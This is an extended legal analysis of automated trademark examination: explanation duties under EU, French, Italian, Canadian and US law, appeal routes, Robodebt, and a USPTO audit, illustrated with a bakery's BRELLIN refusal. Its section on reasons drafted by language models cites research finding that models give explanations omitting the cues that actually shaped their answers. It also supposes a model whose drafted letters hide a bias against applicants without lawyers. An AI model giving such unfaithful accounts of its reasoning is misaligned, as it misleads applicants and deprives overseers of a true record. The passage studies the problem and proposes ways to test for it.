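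EU judges expect reasons clear enough for the losing party to see why it lost and for a court to check the decision. The office doesn't have to answer every argument. It can give one set of reasons for a group of goods, but only if the goods have enough in common for those reasons to fit them all. If the office used a one-sentence template to refuse BRELLIN for bread, ovens and delivery services, its reasons would probably be inadequate. In *EUIPO v Puma* (C-564/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice also expected the office to explain why it had departed from earlier decisions that Puma relied on. A conflict score can't provide that explanation because it doesn't identify any earlier decision.

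The Federal Circuit, the American court that hears many appeals from the USPTO, has set aside refusals because their reasoning had gaps. In *In re Lee* (2002), a patent case, the office's board had relied on "common knowledge and common sense" without evidence, and the court sent the case back. In *In re Guild Mortgage* (2019), which is closer to the bakery's position, the applicant argued that its mark and an earlier one had coexisted for more than 40 years without any sign of confusion. The board upheld the refusal without addressing that argument, so the court vacated its decision. An office that relied only on a score calculated from the register would make the same mistake, because the register doesn't record whether customers were confused.

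### French and Italian rules for algorithms

French law adds notice and an account of the system to the ordinary duty to give reasons. According to data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, a public body that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must state this explicitly. The rule also protects companies and associations, as the same government site explains in *Les algorithmes publics*. The *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (Journal officiel, 2017) requires the body to provide four things in intelligible form if the person asks:

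1. how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
2. the data it processed and where they came from
3. the parameters and any weights, as applied to that person's case
4. the operations the algorithm carried out

If fixed-rule software flagged BRELLIN, the office could answer all four items in a paragraph, stating that the program compared the spelling of BRELLIN with every mark in Class 30, found BRELIN one letter away and passed the pair to an examiner. The third item is harder to answer for a trained model. An office could disclose that spelling counts for 40% of a combined score, but a neural network that compares logos may have millions of internal weights, and listing them would not explain the decision. The decree also exempts secrets protected by law, which could include a supplier's trade secrets.

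Etalab (2020), then the French government's data service, told public bodies that a fully automated decision made since 1 July 2020 is void without the notice. This rule doesn't apply when an examiner refuses BRELLIN after seeing a score. The office would still have to give the bakery the notice, but the bakery probably couldn't have the refusal annulled just because the notice was missing.

In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed more fully automated decisions (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018). But it required the authority to keep enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled the person's case. An authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

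The ruling doesn't exclude every trained model. A model that an office trains, tests and then freezes applies the same parameters to each application, unlike one that updates itself after every examiner's correction without the office's approval. But even a frozen model has to meet the harder requirement of a detailed explanation. The ruling doesn't affect most decision support, because it concerns only decisions based solely on an algorithm.

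Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed similar rules in cases about teachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country, and some who ranked well ended up far from home without learning why. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court allowed public bodies to use algorithms but required the algorithms to be "knowable". People must be able to find out who designed the algorithm, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it applies and what data it uses. The authority must also provide an explanation that translates the technical formula into the underlying legal rule.

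In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court added that a person must be able to check and, if necessary, override the result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also rejected the suppliers' confidentiality as a reason to set aside the duty. In the court's view, companies that provide tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with it. Italy's 2025 AI law has since adopted the idea of knowability for public bodies that use AI.

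The Italian demand for a translation into a legal rule is a useful test for a trademark office. If a rule flags marks that are one letter apart, the office can explain that such marks often look and sound alike, though the rule would also flag CAT and CAR, which have different meanings. If the office uses a trained model, it may have no rule to translate. It can describe what the model does, but an examiner has to supply the legal argument.

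### Canada's graded explanations

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making rates systems by impact from Level I to Level IV and requires departments to give fuller explanations for systems with more impact. At Level I, a department can explain common results in general terms, such as on an FAQ page. From Level II upwards, it must explain each individual refusal, including the system's role, the data, the criteria, the output and the main factors behind the decision. Most applicants would probably ask for this combination of an account of the system and the reasons for the result. The directive adds to an office's other legal duties, so a low score would not allow a trademark office to answer the bakery with only a web page.

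### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when an official made the final decision. The official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page sets these conditions:

- The organisation using the system took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person.
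- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system has to provide them and, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, can't send a rejected applicant to the software vendor instead.

Article 86 doesn't help the bakery, because trademark examination isn't on the Annex III list. The July 2026 amendments didn't change the list's substance, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary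 to the GDPR. It could still help people whose cases a human official decided after seeing a score, since the GDPR right is uncertain in those cases.

It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts to apply. In the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 86 falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A person who asks for an explanation today can therefore argue from the text that the right applies, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

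Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so the duty to explain a decision could take longer to apply to those systems. The separate duty to tell people about a high-risk system also has a grace period (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, 2026), so people may not know that they have anything to ask about.

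Two courts have already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets out questions from a Sofia court about whether a mobile phone customer can learn how a company generated automated invoices. In case C-245/25, reproduced by EU Law Radar, a court asks whether it is enough that an expert has verified the AI's result using professional skill and experience. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86.

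The question about experts matters well beyond that case, because many offices promise that an examiner checks the output. Such a check should not replace an explanation. It makes the refusal of BRELLIN more likely to be right, but the bakery still doesn't know which objection to answer.

### What counts as meaningful information

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, C-203/22, 2025) is the leading EU ruling on how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company objected that it had a trade secret to protect.

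In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had failed to give CK enough information. The company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although she had been denied the phone contract because of the real assessment. The city of Vienna then refused to enforce the judgment because it considered the company's explanation sufficient.

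CK challenged that refusal, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

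The Court of Justice held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The company had to explain them concisely and in plain language, even if the system was complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand either.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different personal data. In an invented example for BRELLIN, the office might tell the baker that the conflict score would fall from 93 to 58 if the name were BRELMOOR, and to 74 if the goods were flour instead of bread. This would help her choose another name, but it would describe only how the system behaves. The office would still have to show that shoppers were likely to be confused.

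The word "actually" may be the most useful part of the ruling. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the assessment it had sold to the phone company. If equal weighting gave a different result, describing that method didn't satisfy the duty.

The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the competent court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Suppliers keep more protection than under the Italian ruling, but they can no longer judge their own claims.

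*Dun & Bradstreet* has the same limits as Article 22, so it might not cover a refusal that an examiner decided, and it wouldn't help a bakery company. The ruling also came more than five years after the Austrian court found in CK's favour, too late to help someone who must answer a refusal within three months.

Trade secrecy should seldom prevent an office from giving its legal reasons. An examiner can explain why BRELLIN resembles BRELIN without revealing any code. If an office can't justify a refusal without disclosing the supplier's method, it probably has no legal reasons apart from the software's score.

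### Two ways to refuse BRELLIN

Suppose the office sends the bakery a letter that reads, in full, "Refused because of BRELIN. Similarity: 93%." The bakery learns which mark blocked its application but not whether the problem is the name, the logo or the goods, so it could only reply that 93% seems too high.

A properly reasoned refusal gives the bakery several points to dispute:

| Point | Reasons in the letter | How the bakery might reply |
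|---|---|---|
| The signs | The words differ by one L and sound the same. Neither has a meaning that would help people tell them apart. The logo shows a sheaf of wheat, which many bakers use. | Buyers notice the logo first, because it is large and unusually drawn. |
| The goods | Shops often sell bread and cakes at the same counter, and the same business often makes both. | The bakery will limit its application to part-baked bread for restaurants. |
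| The likely buyer | Shoppers buy bread quickly and cheaply, and rely on an imperfect memory of the name. | Restaurant buyers order under yearly contracts and know their suppliers. |
| The conclusion | Shoppers would probably think that one business makes both products. | The two businesses have traded in the same town for ten years without confusion. |

Some of these replies would probably fail. An examiner might answer that restaurants buy cakes too, or that people order BRELLIN by name over the phone. But the bakery can decide whether a reply is worth the cost, and an appeal body can see exactly what the parties disagree about.

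The score may still be useful to the bakery. An office could report it in a separate note, with the version of the tool and the search settings, so that the bakery could ask whether the tool had treated its logo correctly. The office shouldn't include the score in its legal reasons unless the examiner can explain what it adds to them.

### Why a score does not show confusion

A similarity score measures only how alike two marks are, which is narrower than the legal test. Gangjee, who describes search results that come with figures such as "71% similarity", quotes an American court's reminder that the question is whether the marks will make people think that the goods come from the same source, "not whether people will confuse the marks". For example, two marks for environmentally friendly products might both be green and show a tree. Shoppers could find them similar and still not be confused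 about the source, because so many products of that kind look the same.

A system can also misjudge how similar the goods are. Soft toys for toddlers and role-playing board games for teenagers are both in Class 28, but they have different buyers. EU law expressly provides that goods are not similar merely because they are in the same class. Gangjee suspects that search algorithms nevertheless treat closeness in the classification as a sign of risk.

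A score based on the register also doesn't account for whether a registration could be cancelled. If the owner of BRELIN stopped selling cakes years ago, the registration may be open to cancellation, but the score will still be 93. The score leaves out other facts that decide some cases, such as how carefully customers choose, what languages they speak and whether anyone has ever confused the two bakeries.

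Better calibration doesn't solve the problem. Suppose examiners had refused 930 of 1,000 past applications with a score of 93. The score would then predict examiners' decisions well, but those refusals are only indirect evidence about people who buy bread. Examiners also accepted the other 70 applications, and the bakery is entitled to know why BRELLIN isn't like them.

The forecast may also rest on an irrelevant pattern. Gangjee gives an example from Peter Keyngnaert, a researcher at the search company CompuMark. A new company files 50 applications on one day, and all fail because they name class 54, which does not exist, instead of class 34. A model trained on the results might associate refusal with that company or that date, which are real patterns in the data but have nothing to do with trademark law.

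Gangjee worries that clear percentages will tempt people to reduce the legal test to two factors, the marks and the goods. The temptation is understandable, since numbers are easier to compare than arguments. Showing separate scores for spelling, sound, meaning and images would help a little, because the examiner could see what the system had detected, but it wouldn't add the missing facts about buyers.

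### Reasons drafted by a language model

A language model can turn the bare score into a letter much like the reasoned refusal of BRELLIN, discussing the missing L, the bakery counter and the hurried shopper. Every sentence may be correct, but these may not be the reasons for the result. If one system calculates the score and a language model then drafts the letter, the language model has no access to what raised the score, so it writes a plausible case for a conclusion it was given.

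Even when the same model makes a decision and explains it, the explanation can leave out what influenced the decision. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead offered arguments for the answer. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint in only about 25% of the cases where it used one. Newer models may do better, but an office would need to test the model it uses.

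Suppose a model has learned that people who file without a lawyer are refused more often, and recommends refusing BRELLIN partly for that reason. The draft letter mentions only the marks, the goods and the buyer, so the examiner finds nothing wrong and signs it. For marks as close as BRELLIN and BRELIN, the refusal is probably right anyway. In a borderline case, the applicant may lose because it had no lawyer, and nobody could tell from the letter.

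### Human reasons written afterwards

People, too, can reach a decision before they work out the reasons for it. An experienced examiner may see in a second that BRELLIN conflicts with BRELIN, then spend half an hour writing down why. People are also poor judges of what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

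Courts have long checked whether the stated reasons fit the law and the evidence, and American judges generally don't question officials about their private thoughts. Nobody can provide a perfect record of the examiner's thinking, so it would be odd to demand one of the model's internal workings. If the examiner checks each reason in the draft and would refuse BRELLIN on those reasons alone, the refusal letter can meet the ordinary duty to explain even though a model wrote it.

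Writing reasons can change an examiner's mind. An examiner who starts to write a refusal may find that the argument about the goods doesn't work, and accept the application instead. A drafting tool told to write a refusal will usually produce an argument even when it's a weak one. To keep some of the benefit of writing reasons, the examiner can write down the main ground in a sentence before asking for a draft. In doubtful cases, the office could also have the tool draft an acceptance, and require the examiner to explain why the refusal is better.

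A hidden influence also does more damage in a model than in one examiner, because the model can apply it to every file. Reading the letters won't reveal it, so the office has to test for it. It could take 500 old applications, change only whether the applicant had a lawyer, and run them through the model again. If 25 recommendations changed, an irrelevant fact would be affecting 5% of the sample. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an account of what the system actually did, and an office that has never run such a test can't be confident that its account is true.

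An examiner who reaches a conclusion and then writes the reasons before sending the letter is doing ordinary legal work. Reasons that the office finds only after the bakery complains usually come too late, under *Chenery* in the United States and under the general EU rule that reasons must accompany the decision. Late reasons are even less reliable when the office used a language model, because by then it may be using a newer version that would have accepted BRELLIN. The office should therefore save the score, the draft, the model version and the examiner's changes on the day it sends the refusal.

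## Appeal and correction of automated decisions

The bakery has a limited time to contest its refusal. The United States, the European Union and Australia each have at least one appeal body that decides afresh whether the mark qualifies for registration. A fresh decision corrects most software errors for the applicant who appeals, because a board that compares BRELLIN and BRELIN itself doesn't need the conflict score. But the board doesn't have to find out why the score was wrong, so the tool may keep making the same mistake in other applications.

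### Three routes for BRELLIN

The American fees in the table come mainly from *USPTO Trademark Fees*, a list by the law firm BPM Legal, and the Australian appeal deadlines from LegalVision's *Appealing a Decision of the Trade Marks Registrar*.

| Who decides | Deadline for the bakery | Main fees | Whether it decides afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| US examining attorney | Three months, plus three more for $125 | None for a reply | Yes |
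| US Trademark Trial and Appeal Board | The same period, counted from the final refusal | $225 per class, and $200 for the brief | Yes, on the evidence already filed |
| US Federal Circuit | 63 days | About $600 | Only on questions of law |
| US district court, instead of the Federal Circuit | 63 days | About $400, plus the office's expenses | Yes, where the bakery brings new evidence |
| EUIPO Boards of Appeal | Two months to appeal, four to give grounds | €720 | Yes |
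| EU General Court | Two months and ten days | None | No. It reviews lawfulness |
| Australian registrar | Usually 15 months from the first adverse report to win acceptance | A fee for a hearing | Yes |
| Australian Federal Court | 21 days | More than A$1,000 | Yes, with new evidence |
| Australian Administrative Review Tribunal | 28 days | More than A$1,000 | Yes, but it can't hear this refusal |

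In the United States, the reply to the examining attorney is important because the Board generally refuses evidence that arrives after an appeal has begun. The bakery should therefore ask for any search records and file its own evidence early. Foreign applicants who use the Madrid system, which extends a trademark from one country to others, get six months to reply with no extension, according to the USPTO's *Response forms*.

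After a final refusal, the bakery can ask the examining attorney to reconsider, but this doesn't extend the time for an appeal. If it only asks for reconsideration and the examining attorney says no, the bakery loses the application once the appeal deadline passes. According to the USPTO's *Ex Parte Appeals from Refusals of Applications* (2025), a chapter of the Board's manual, the director's practice is then to deny a petition to revive it. The bakery can avoid this by filing an appeal and a request for reconsideration on the same day. The Board then suspends the appeal while the examining attorney reconsiders the refusal.

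The Board decides for itself whether the marks conflict, but it won't review the class of the goods. An applicant can challenge the class by petitioning the director, which costs $400 according to the fee schedule on CustomsMobile. If the examining attorney insisted on a wrong class that software had suggested and also refused to register BRELLIN because of BRELIN, the bakery would need both an appeal and a petition.

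The choice of court depends on whether the bakery has new evidence. The Federal Circuit works from the Board's record and accepts the Board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. A district court can hear new evidence, such as an expert's test of the search tool, but the bakery must pay the office's expenses there even if it wins. Those expenses probably don't include the salaries of the office's lawyers, because the Supreme Court excluded them under similar wording in patent law in *Peter v. NantKwest* (2019).

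In the EU, the bakery would appeal against the Opposition Division's decision to the Boards of Appeal. The refusal has no effect while the appeal is pending. The Boards can do anything the Opposition Division could have done, though they generally stay within the points the parties raised. The General Court then checks whether the board applied the law correctly. It can alter the board's decision in some cases, but it doesn't consider evidence the board never saw. The bakery must have a lawyer there, which will cost far more than the €720. The bakery can go on to the Court of Justice only if that court agrees the case raises an issue important to EU law as a whole.

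On appeal, Australia's Federal Court decides the case afresh and doesn't presume that the registrar was right. *IP year in review* (Burns and Stiel, 2026) reports that appeals in 2025 strongly favoured parties seeking to overturn a decision. This is weak evidence about the registrar's ordinary decisions, because people seldom pay for a court case they expect to lose. The tribunal is less formal than the court, but it hears only a few trademark matters, such as a refusal to extend a deadline.

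### Replacing a computer's decision

If a program refused BRELLIN under section 222A of Australia's Trade Marks Act, the registrar could correct the refusal without going to court. Subsection (3) lets the registrar substitute a new decision if satisfied that the program's decision is "incorrect". Only the registrar or a delegate can use this power, and the section sets no time limit.

The registrar doesn't have to show that the program malfunctioned. A program might work as designed and still wrongly refuse BRELLIN because it had no record of the bakery's earlier use. It is less clear whether the registrar can replace a defensible decision just because an examiner would have weighed the marks differently.

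The bakery can't make the registrar use this power. AJ Park asked in 2018 whether applicants would have a right to request reconsideration without an appeal, and the section still contains no procedure for such a request. The bakery can write a letter, but it should also file its court appeal within 21 days in case nobody answers.

The registrar can also use the power against an applicant, by replacing a computer's acceptance with a refusal. By contrast, section 495B of Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to replace certain computer-made decisions only with ones that are more favourable to the applicant. A similar limit in trademark law would protect the bakery, but it would prevent the registrar from using the power to help the owner of BRELIN.

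Replacing an acceptance probably becomes much harder after registration. Subsection (3) covers decisions, but registering an accepted and unopposed mark is an obligation, which the section lists separately. Replacing the acceptance could therefore leave the registration in place. Revoking a registration under section 84A has stricter conditions, including a 12-month limit for notice and a chance to be heard. IPwars' *Brown Nose Day* (2026), a lawyer's note on a recent appeal, stresses that the 12 months run from the entry on the register, not from the filing date. A court would be unlikely to let the registrar avoid these conditions by calling a revocation a replacement.

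Section 224 could also help someone who misses a deadline because of software. The registrar must extend the time if the cause was an error by the registrar, an employee or a person providing services to the office (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). That last group seems to include a software supplier. If a supplier's faulty program sent the bakery's notice to the wrong address, the bakery would be entitled to the extension.

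Article 103 of the EU Trade Mark Regulation requires the EUIPO to revoke a decision that contains an obvious error attributable to the office, whether a person or a program made the error. The office must consult the parties first and revoke the decision within one year. This would cover a refusal that named the wrong earlier mark, but probably not a refusal of BRELLIN for being too similar to BRELIN, since people can reasonably disagree about whether the two marks would be confused.

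### Human review on request

An applicant may want a person to review the case without the cost of a formal appeal. Vought's M-25-21 memorandum provides for such a review for individuals affected by high-impact AI in American agencies, and Article 22C of the UK's data protection law does so for people affected by significant decisions made by software alone.

The American promise can apply even if an examiner signed the refusal, but it may add little in practice because an agency is allowed to use its existing appeal process. The USPTO could just send the bakery to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board.

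The British right is stronger but covers fewer cases. A baker who trades in her own name can complain to the data protection regulator or go to court if the office refuses to provide human intervention. She doesn't have this right if she has incorporated the bakery or if an examiner was meaningfully involved in the original decision. Neither the memorandum nor Article 22C specifies how many days the review may take, and a request under either doesn't extend the deadline for a trademark appeal.

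A review can easily repeat the original mistake. If the reviewer opens the file, sees BRELIN with a conflict score of 93 and confirms the refusal, the baker has learned only that a second person trusts the score. A useful review would go further:

1. The reviewer compares the marks and goods before seeing the score, and writes down a provisional view.
2. The reviewer reads the baker's objection and any evidence the system didn't have, such as old invoices that show earlier use.
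3. The reviewer checks what went into the system, including the class, the filing date and the image of the logo.
4. The reviewer applies the legal test to likely buyers, and can change the result without asking a manager.

The reviewer should also be someone who didn't approve the refusal. A review like this takes longer than a glance at the score, but relatively few people ask for one. To use invented figures, if an office refused 100,000 applications a year, 2% of the applicants asked for review and each review took 45 minutes, the reviews would take 1,500 hours a year, which is about one full-time employee's workload.

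### When the office wrongly accepts a mark

If a search tool misses the earlier trademark BRELIN and the office accepts a bakery's application for BRELLIN, the bakery has no reason to complain. The owner of BRELIN has reason to object but no refusal to appeal, and it may not know about the acceptance. It has to notice the publication and then pay to start its own case.

In the United States, opposing BRELLIN costs $600 for one class, compared with $425 for the bakery's appeal and brief. Anyone who believes the registration would harm them can ask for more time to oppose, and the first 30 extra days are free. The owner could also send a letter of protest for $150. The letter gives the office evidence of a conflict but doesn't make the sender a party to the case, so it suits an owner who can't afford an opposition.

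After registration, the owner of the earlier mark can petition to cancel BRELLIN, but generally has only five years to do so on the basis of confusion between the marks. Congress created two quicker cancellation procedures in 2020, but they cover only marks that lacked the required use in commerce (Federal Register, 2021). They wouldn't help here because the bakery does sell bread under the BRELLIN name.

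The EUIPO does more to alert owners. When it publishes an application, it notifies the owners of earlier EU trademarks that its own search found, unless they have opted out. An owner has three months from publication to file an opposition, which costs €320. This is a sensible way to help small businesses that can't afford a monitoring service, but it depends on the same kind of search that might have missed the conflict, so BRELIN's owner gets no letter if the tool leaves BRELIN off its list.

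In Australia, a trademark owner can appeal to a court if the registrar revokes its registration under section 84A, but a competitor who wants a revocation has no equivalent right of appeal if the registrar declines. The registrar has no duty to consider the competitor's request. In *Foxtel Management Pty Limited v Registrar of Trade Marks* (2019), an interested party had missed the deadline for giving notice that it would oppose a mark. The registrar declined to revoke the registration, and the Federal Court of Australia dismissed an application for judicial review.

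The owner of BRELIN could still ask an Australian court to cancel the bakery's registration on the grounds available in an opposition. For some of these grounds, the court may leave a confusing mark on the register if the mark's registered owner shows that the problem did not arise through its act or fault. The bakery could argue that it had nothing to do with the faulty search, though it did choose the name.

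The bakery has a good claim to protection at this stage, since it may have spent years building a business around a registration that the office said was valid. But protecting the bakery leaves the owner of BRELIN to bear the consequences of the office's mistake, which that owner had even less to do with.

The difference in appeal rights also distorts what an office learns about its software. Suppose a tool causes 100 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful acceptances. Thirty of the refused applicants appeal and win, while only five owners of earlier marks notice and oppose successfully. A manager who counts successful challenges would conclude the tool is too strict, and might loosen it. Appeals would fall, but wrongful acceptances would rise.

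### Flags that delay an application

Some automated steps harm an applicant without producing a decision. Suppose the USPTO buys the fraud-detection software it asked vendors about in April 2026, and the software diverts the bakery's BRELLIN application for administrative review because the bakery uses its accountant's address, which forty other applicants also use. The bakery cannot appeal the diversion, because the Board hears appeals only from final actions and from repeated refusals or requirements.

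The bakery could petition the director to use the office's supervisory authority, but only if it knew about the flag. An applicant who expects to wait six months anyway would have trouble telling a diverted application from a slow one. American courts can order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, and EU courts can hear a case against a body that fails to act within two months of a formal request. But such a lawsuit would often take longer than the delay.

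If fraud is rare, even an accurate fraud detector can flag more honest applications than fraudulent ones. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of those and 3% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,800 fraudulent applications and 2,940 honest ones, so 62% of the flagged applications would be honest.

The USPTO already acts against large numbers of suspicious filings, but it hasn't attributed that work to automation. Its *Fighting fraud* (2026), published in May, announced that the office had issued 11 administrative orders in six months, aimed at removing about 10,500 applications and registrations. The office had removed more than 52,000 in the previous fiscal year. The reasons for the recent orders included improper signatures, false information and filing firms that practised law without authorisation. The announcement doesn't mention AI or any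 other detection software. The office asked vendors about detection tools in April, so those tools could hardly have produced most of these orders, though staff may have used older ones to find patterns.

The average order covered about 950 filings, so a small business could lose its application because of what its filing firm did. But the office publishes these orders, so an affected business can read the reasons and try to answer them, unlike a business whose application is only waiting in a special queue.

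An office can give flagged applicants similar protection without revealing how it detects fraud. It could tell the bakery that it has held the application and ask for specific proof, such as a photograph of the shop. It could then release the file after 20 working days unless an official signs a reason for holding it longer. If the office refuses the application, it should issue a formal decision that the bakery can appeal.

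### Robodebt and repeated errors

In its drafting guidance on automation, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) mentions the danger of making many inaccurate decisions in a short time. Robodebt, which ran in Australia from 2015 to 2019, is the clearest example of why individual appeals don't deal with that danger. The scheme didn't use AI, and its central error was a simple calculation.

The government's welfare agency took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and averaged it over the period the employers gave, which was often a whole year. It compared the average with the income people had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the figures differed, the agency asked the person to explain. Many people didn't reply or no longer had their payslips, and the agency used the average to calculate a debt.

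For example, a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights. The student correctly declares no income for those fortnights. The system averages the earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so it treats A$13,000 as undeclared income from the time on benefits.

The method also had a basic legal defect, because the amount of a benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight, and a yearly average doesn't prove that. The agency also left people to disprove debts it had never established. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful claims at no less than A$1.76 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected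 about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Officials had received warnings well before then. In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that debts based on averages would be unlawful without new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them. The Ombudsman also investigated that year, and the Royal Commission later found that officials had set out to mislead the investigation. In 2018 a law firm also concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice as a draft.

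Even a court case could end without a ruling. After Madeleine Masterton sued over her debt in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Her case and some tribunal appeals helped the people who brought them, but the system kept sending letters to others. Many people who didn't appeal assumed that the government's figures must be right.

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. She called for a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. She also wanted a body to monitor and audit automation, publication of important first-level tribunal decisions, and a system for alerting the department's senior lawyers to those decisions.

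The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, fully or in principle, in November 2023. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. The same reform revived the Administrative Review Council, which can look for problems that affect many cases. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. The general framework for automated decisions is still unfinished more than three years after the report.

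A trademark office could make a similar mistake with far smaller sums at stake. Suppose a faulty version of a search tool leads to 1,000 wrongful refusals. If 3% of the applicants appeal and all of them win, the office will correct 30 refusals and leave 970 in place. To correct those, someone has to send each successful appeal to the official responsible for the tool. That official can look for the fault, identify the other affected files and reopen them without waiting for the applicants to ask.

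Australia's replacement power suits this task well if the program made the refusals itself, because the registrar can act at any time and without a request. The EUIPO would have a year and could correct only obvious errors. The USPTO would have more difficulty with applicants who missed their deadlines, because it can generally revive an abandoned application only if the delay was unintentional. A bakery that read its refusal, believed it and deliberately gave up might not qualify. It could apply for BRELLIN again, but it would lose its original filing date.

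## Public registers, impact assessments and audits

An office can learn from appeals that its search tool misses certain marks, but the owner of BRELIN may never hear about it. Outsiders have to rely on what the office publishes and what auditors find. Offices describe their systems in public inventories, also called registers, and examine a system's likely effects in impact assessments. Both are the office's own account of its system, but an auditor can ask for the evidence behind them.

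### The inspector general's audit

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Commerce Department, the USPTO's parent, audits the department's agencies and reports to Congress. In April 2025, OIG published *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence*. The USPTO had six AI tools in use when the audit began in March 2024. The auditors tested two of them against six governance practices from a framework by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Both were patent tools, one for classifying applications and the other for helping examiners search for earlier inventions.

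Neither tool had measurable objectives. An early business case for the classification tool set a target that "less than X% of the documents" should lead to a challenge from an examiner, and nobody replaced the X with a number. For the search tool, the office counted how many examiners used it but not whether their searches improved. One official told the auditors that the office had broadly treated releasing the tool as success. By July 2024 the office had spent about $71.5 million on the search tool and couldn't say whether it provided the intended benefit.

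The auditors also surveyed 8,805 patent examiners, and 1,822 replied. Among those who had used the search tool's two AI features, 40% were satisfied with one and 36% with the other. The auditors acknowledged that these figures don't represent the whole staff, since only a fifth of examiners responded. But the office had only just begun collecting its own evidence on whether the tool helped. Only 56% of respondents knew that the office used AI to label what an application claims, even though that label affects how much time an examiner gets for it.

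The finding about risk applies most directly to other kinds of tools. The USPTO had no risk management plan specific to AI and relied on the security approval that every system needs before it can operate. That approval mainly covers cybersecurity and privacy, so, like FedRAMP certification, it doesn't show whether a search tool would find BRELIN.

The inspector general's office made five recommendations:

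1. Set measurable objectives and success criteria for future AI systems during planning, and link them to the technical specifications.
2. Write such objectives and criteria for the two tools in the audit.
3. Involve users and other affected people, such as the public, earlier in a project.
4. Create a risk management plan for AI that requires a separate analysis of each system.
5. Apply AI-specific risk management to the two tools.

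Coke Morgan Stewart, then the USPTO's acting director, accepted all five recommendations while describing the office's AI practices as "among the most robust in the federal government". Accepting the recommendations and making that claim could both be reasonable if other agencies were doing worse. Stewart pointed to an AI governance council created in January 2024 and a risk framework that staff had been drafting since May 2024. The office had also explored comparing automatic classification with contractors' work, which would produce the kind of result the auditors had looked for and not found.

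Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists all five recommendations as still unimplemented on 30 September 2025. Five months is a short time for changes like these, but the same list includes a recommendation made to the USPTO in June 2019. An inspector general can keep reporting that a recommendation is open but can't force an office to carry it out.

The audit doesn't show that the trademark tools have the same faults. It covered events up to October 2024, when the USPTO was still developing its trademark image search. The recommendations are addressed to the commissioner for patents and the chief information officer, so their effect on trademark tools depends largely on the chief information officer. The first recommendation would suit Class ACT well, since the USPTO announced the tool's speed but didn't publish its error rate.

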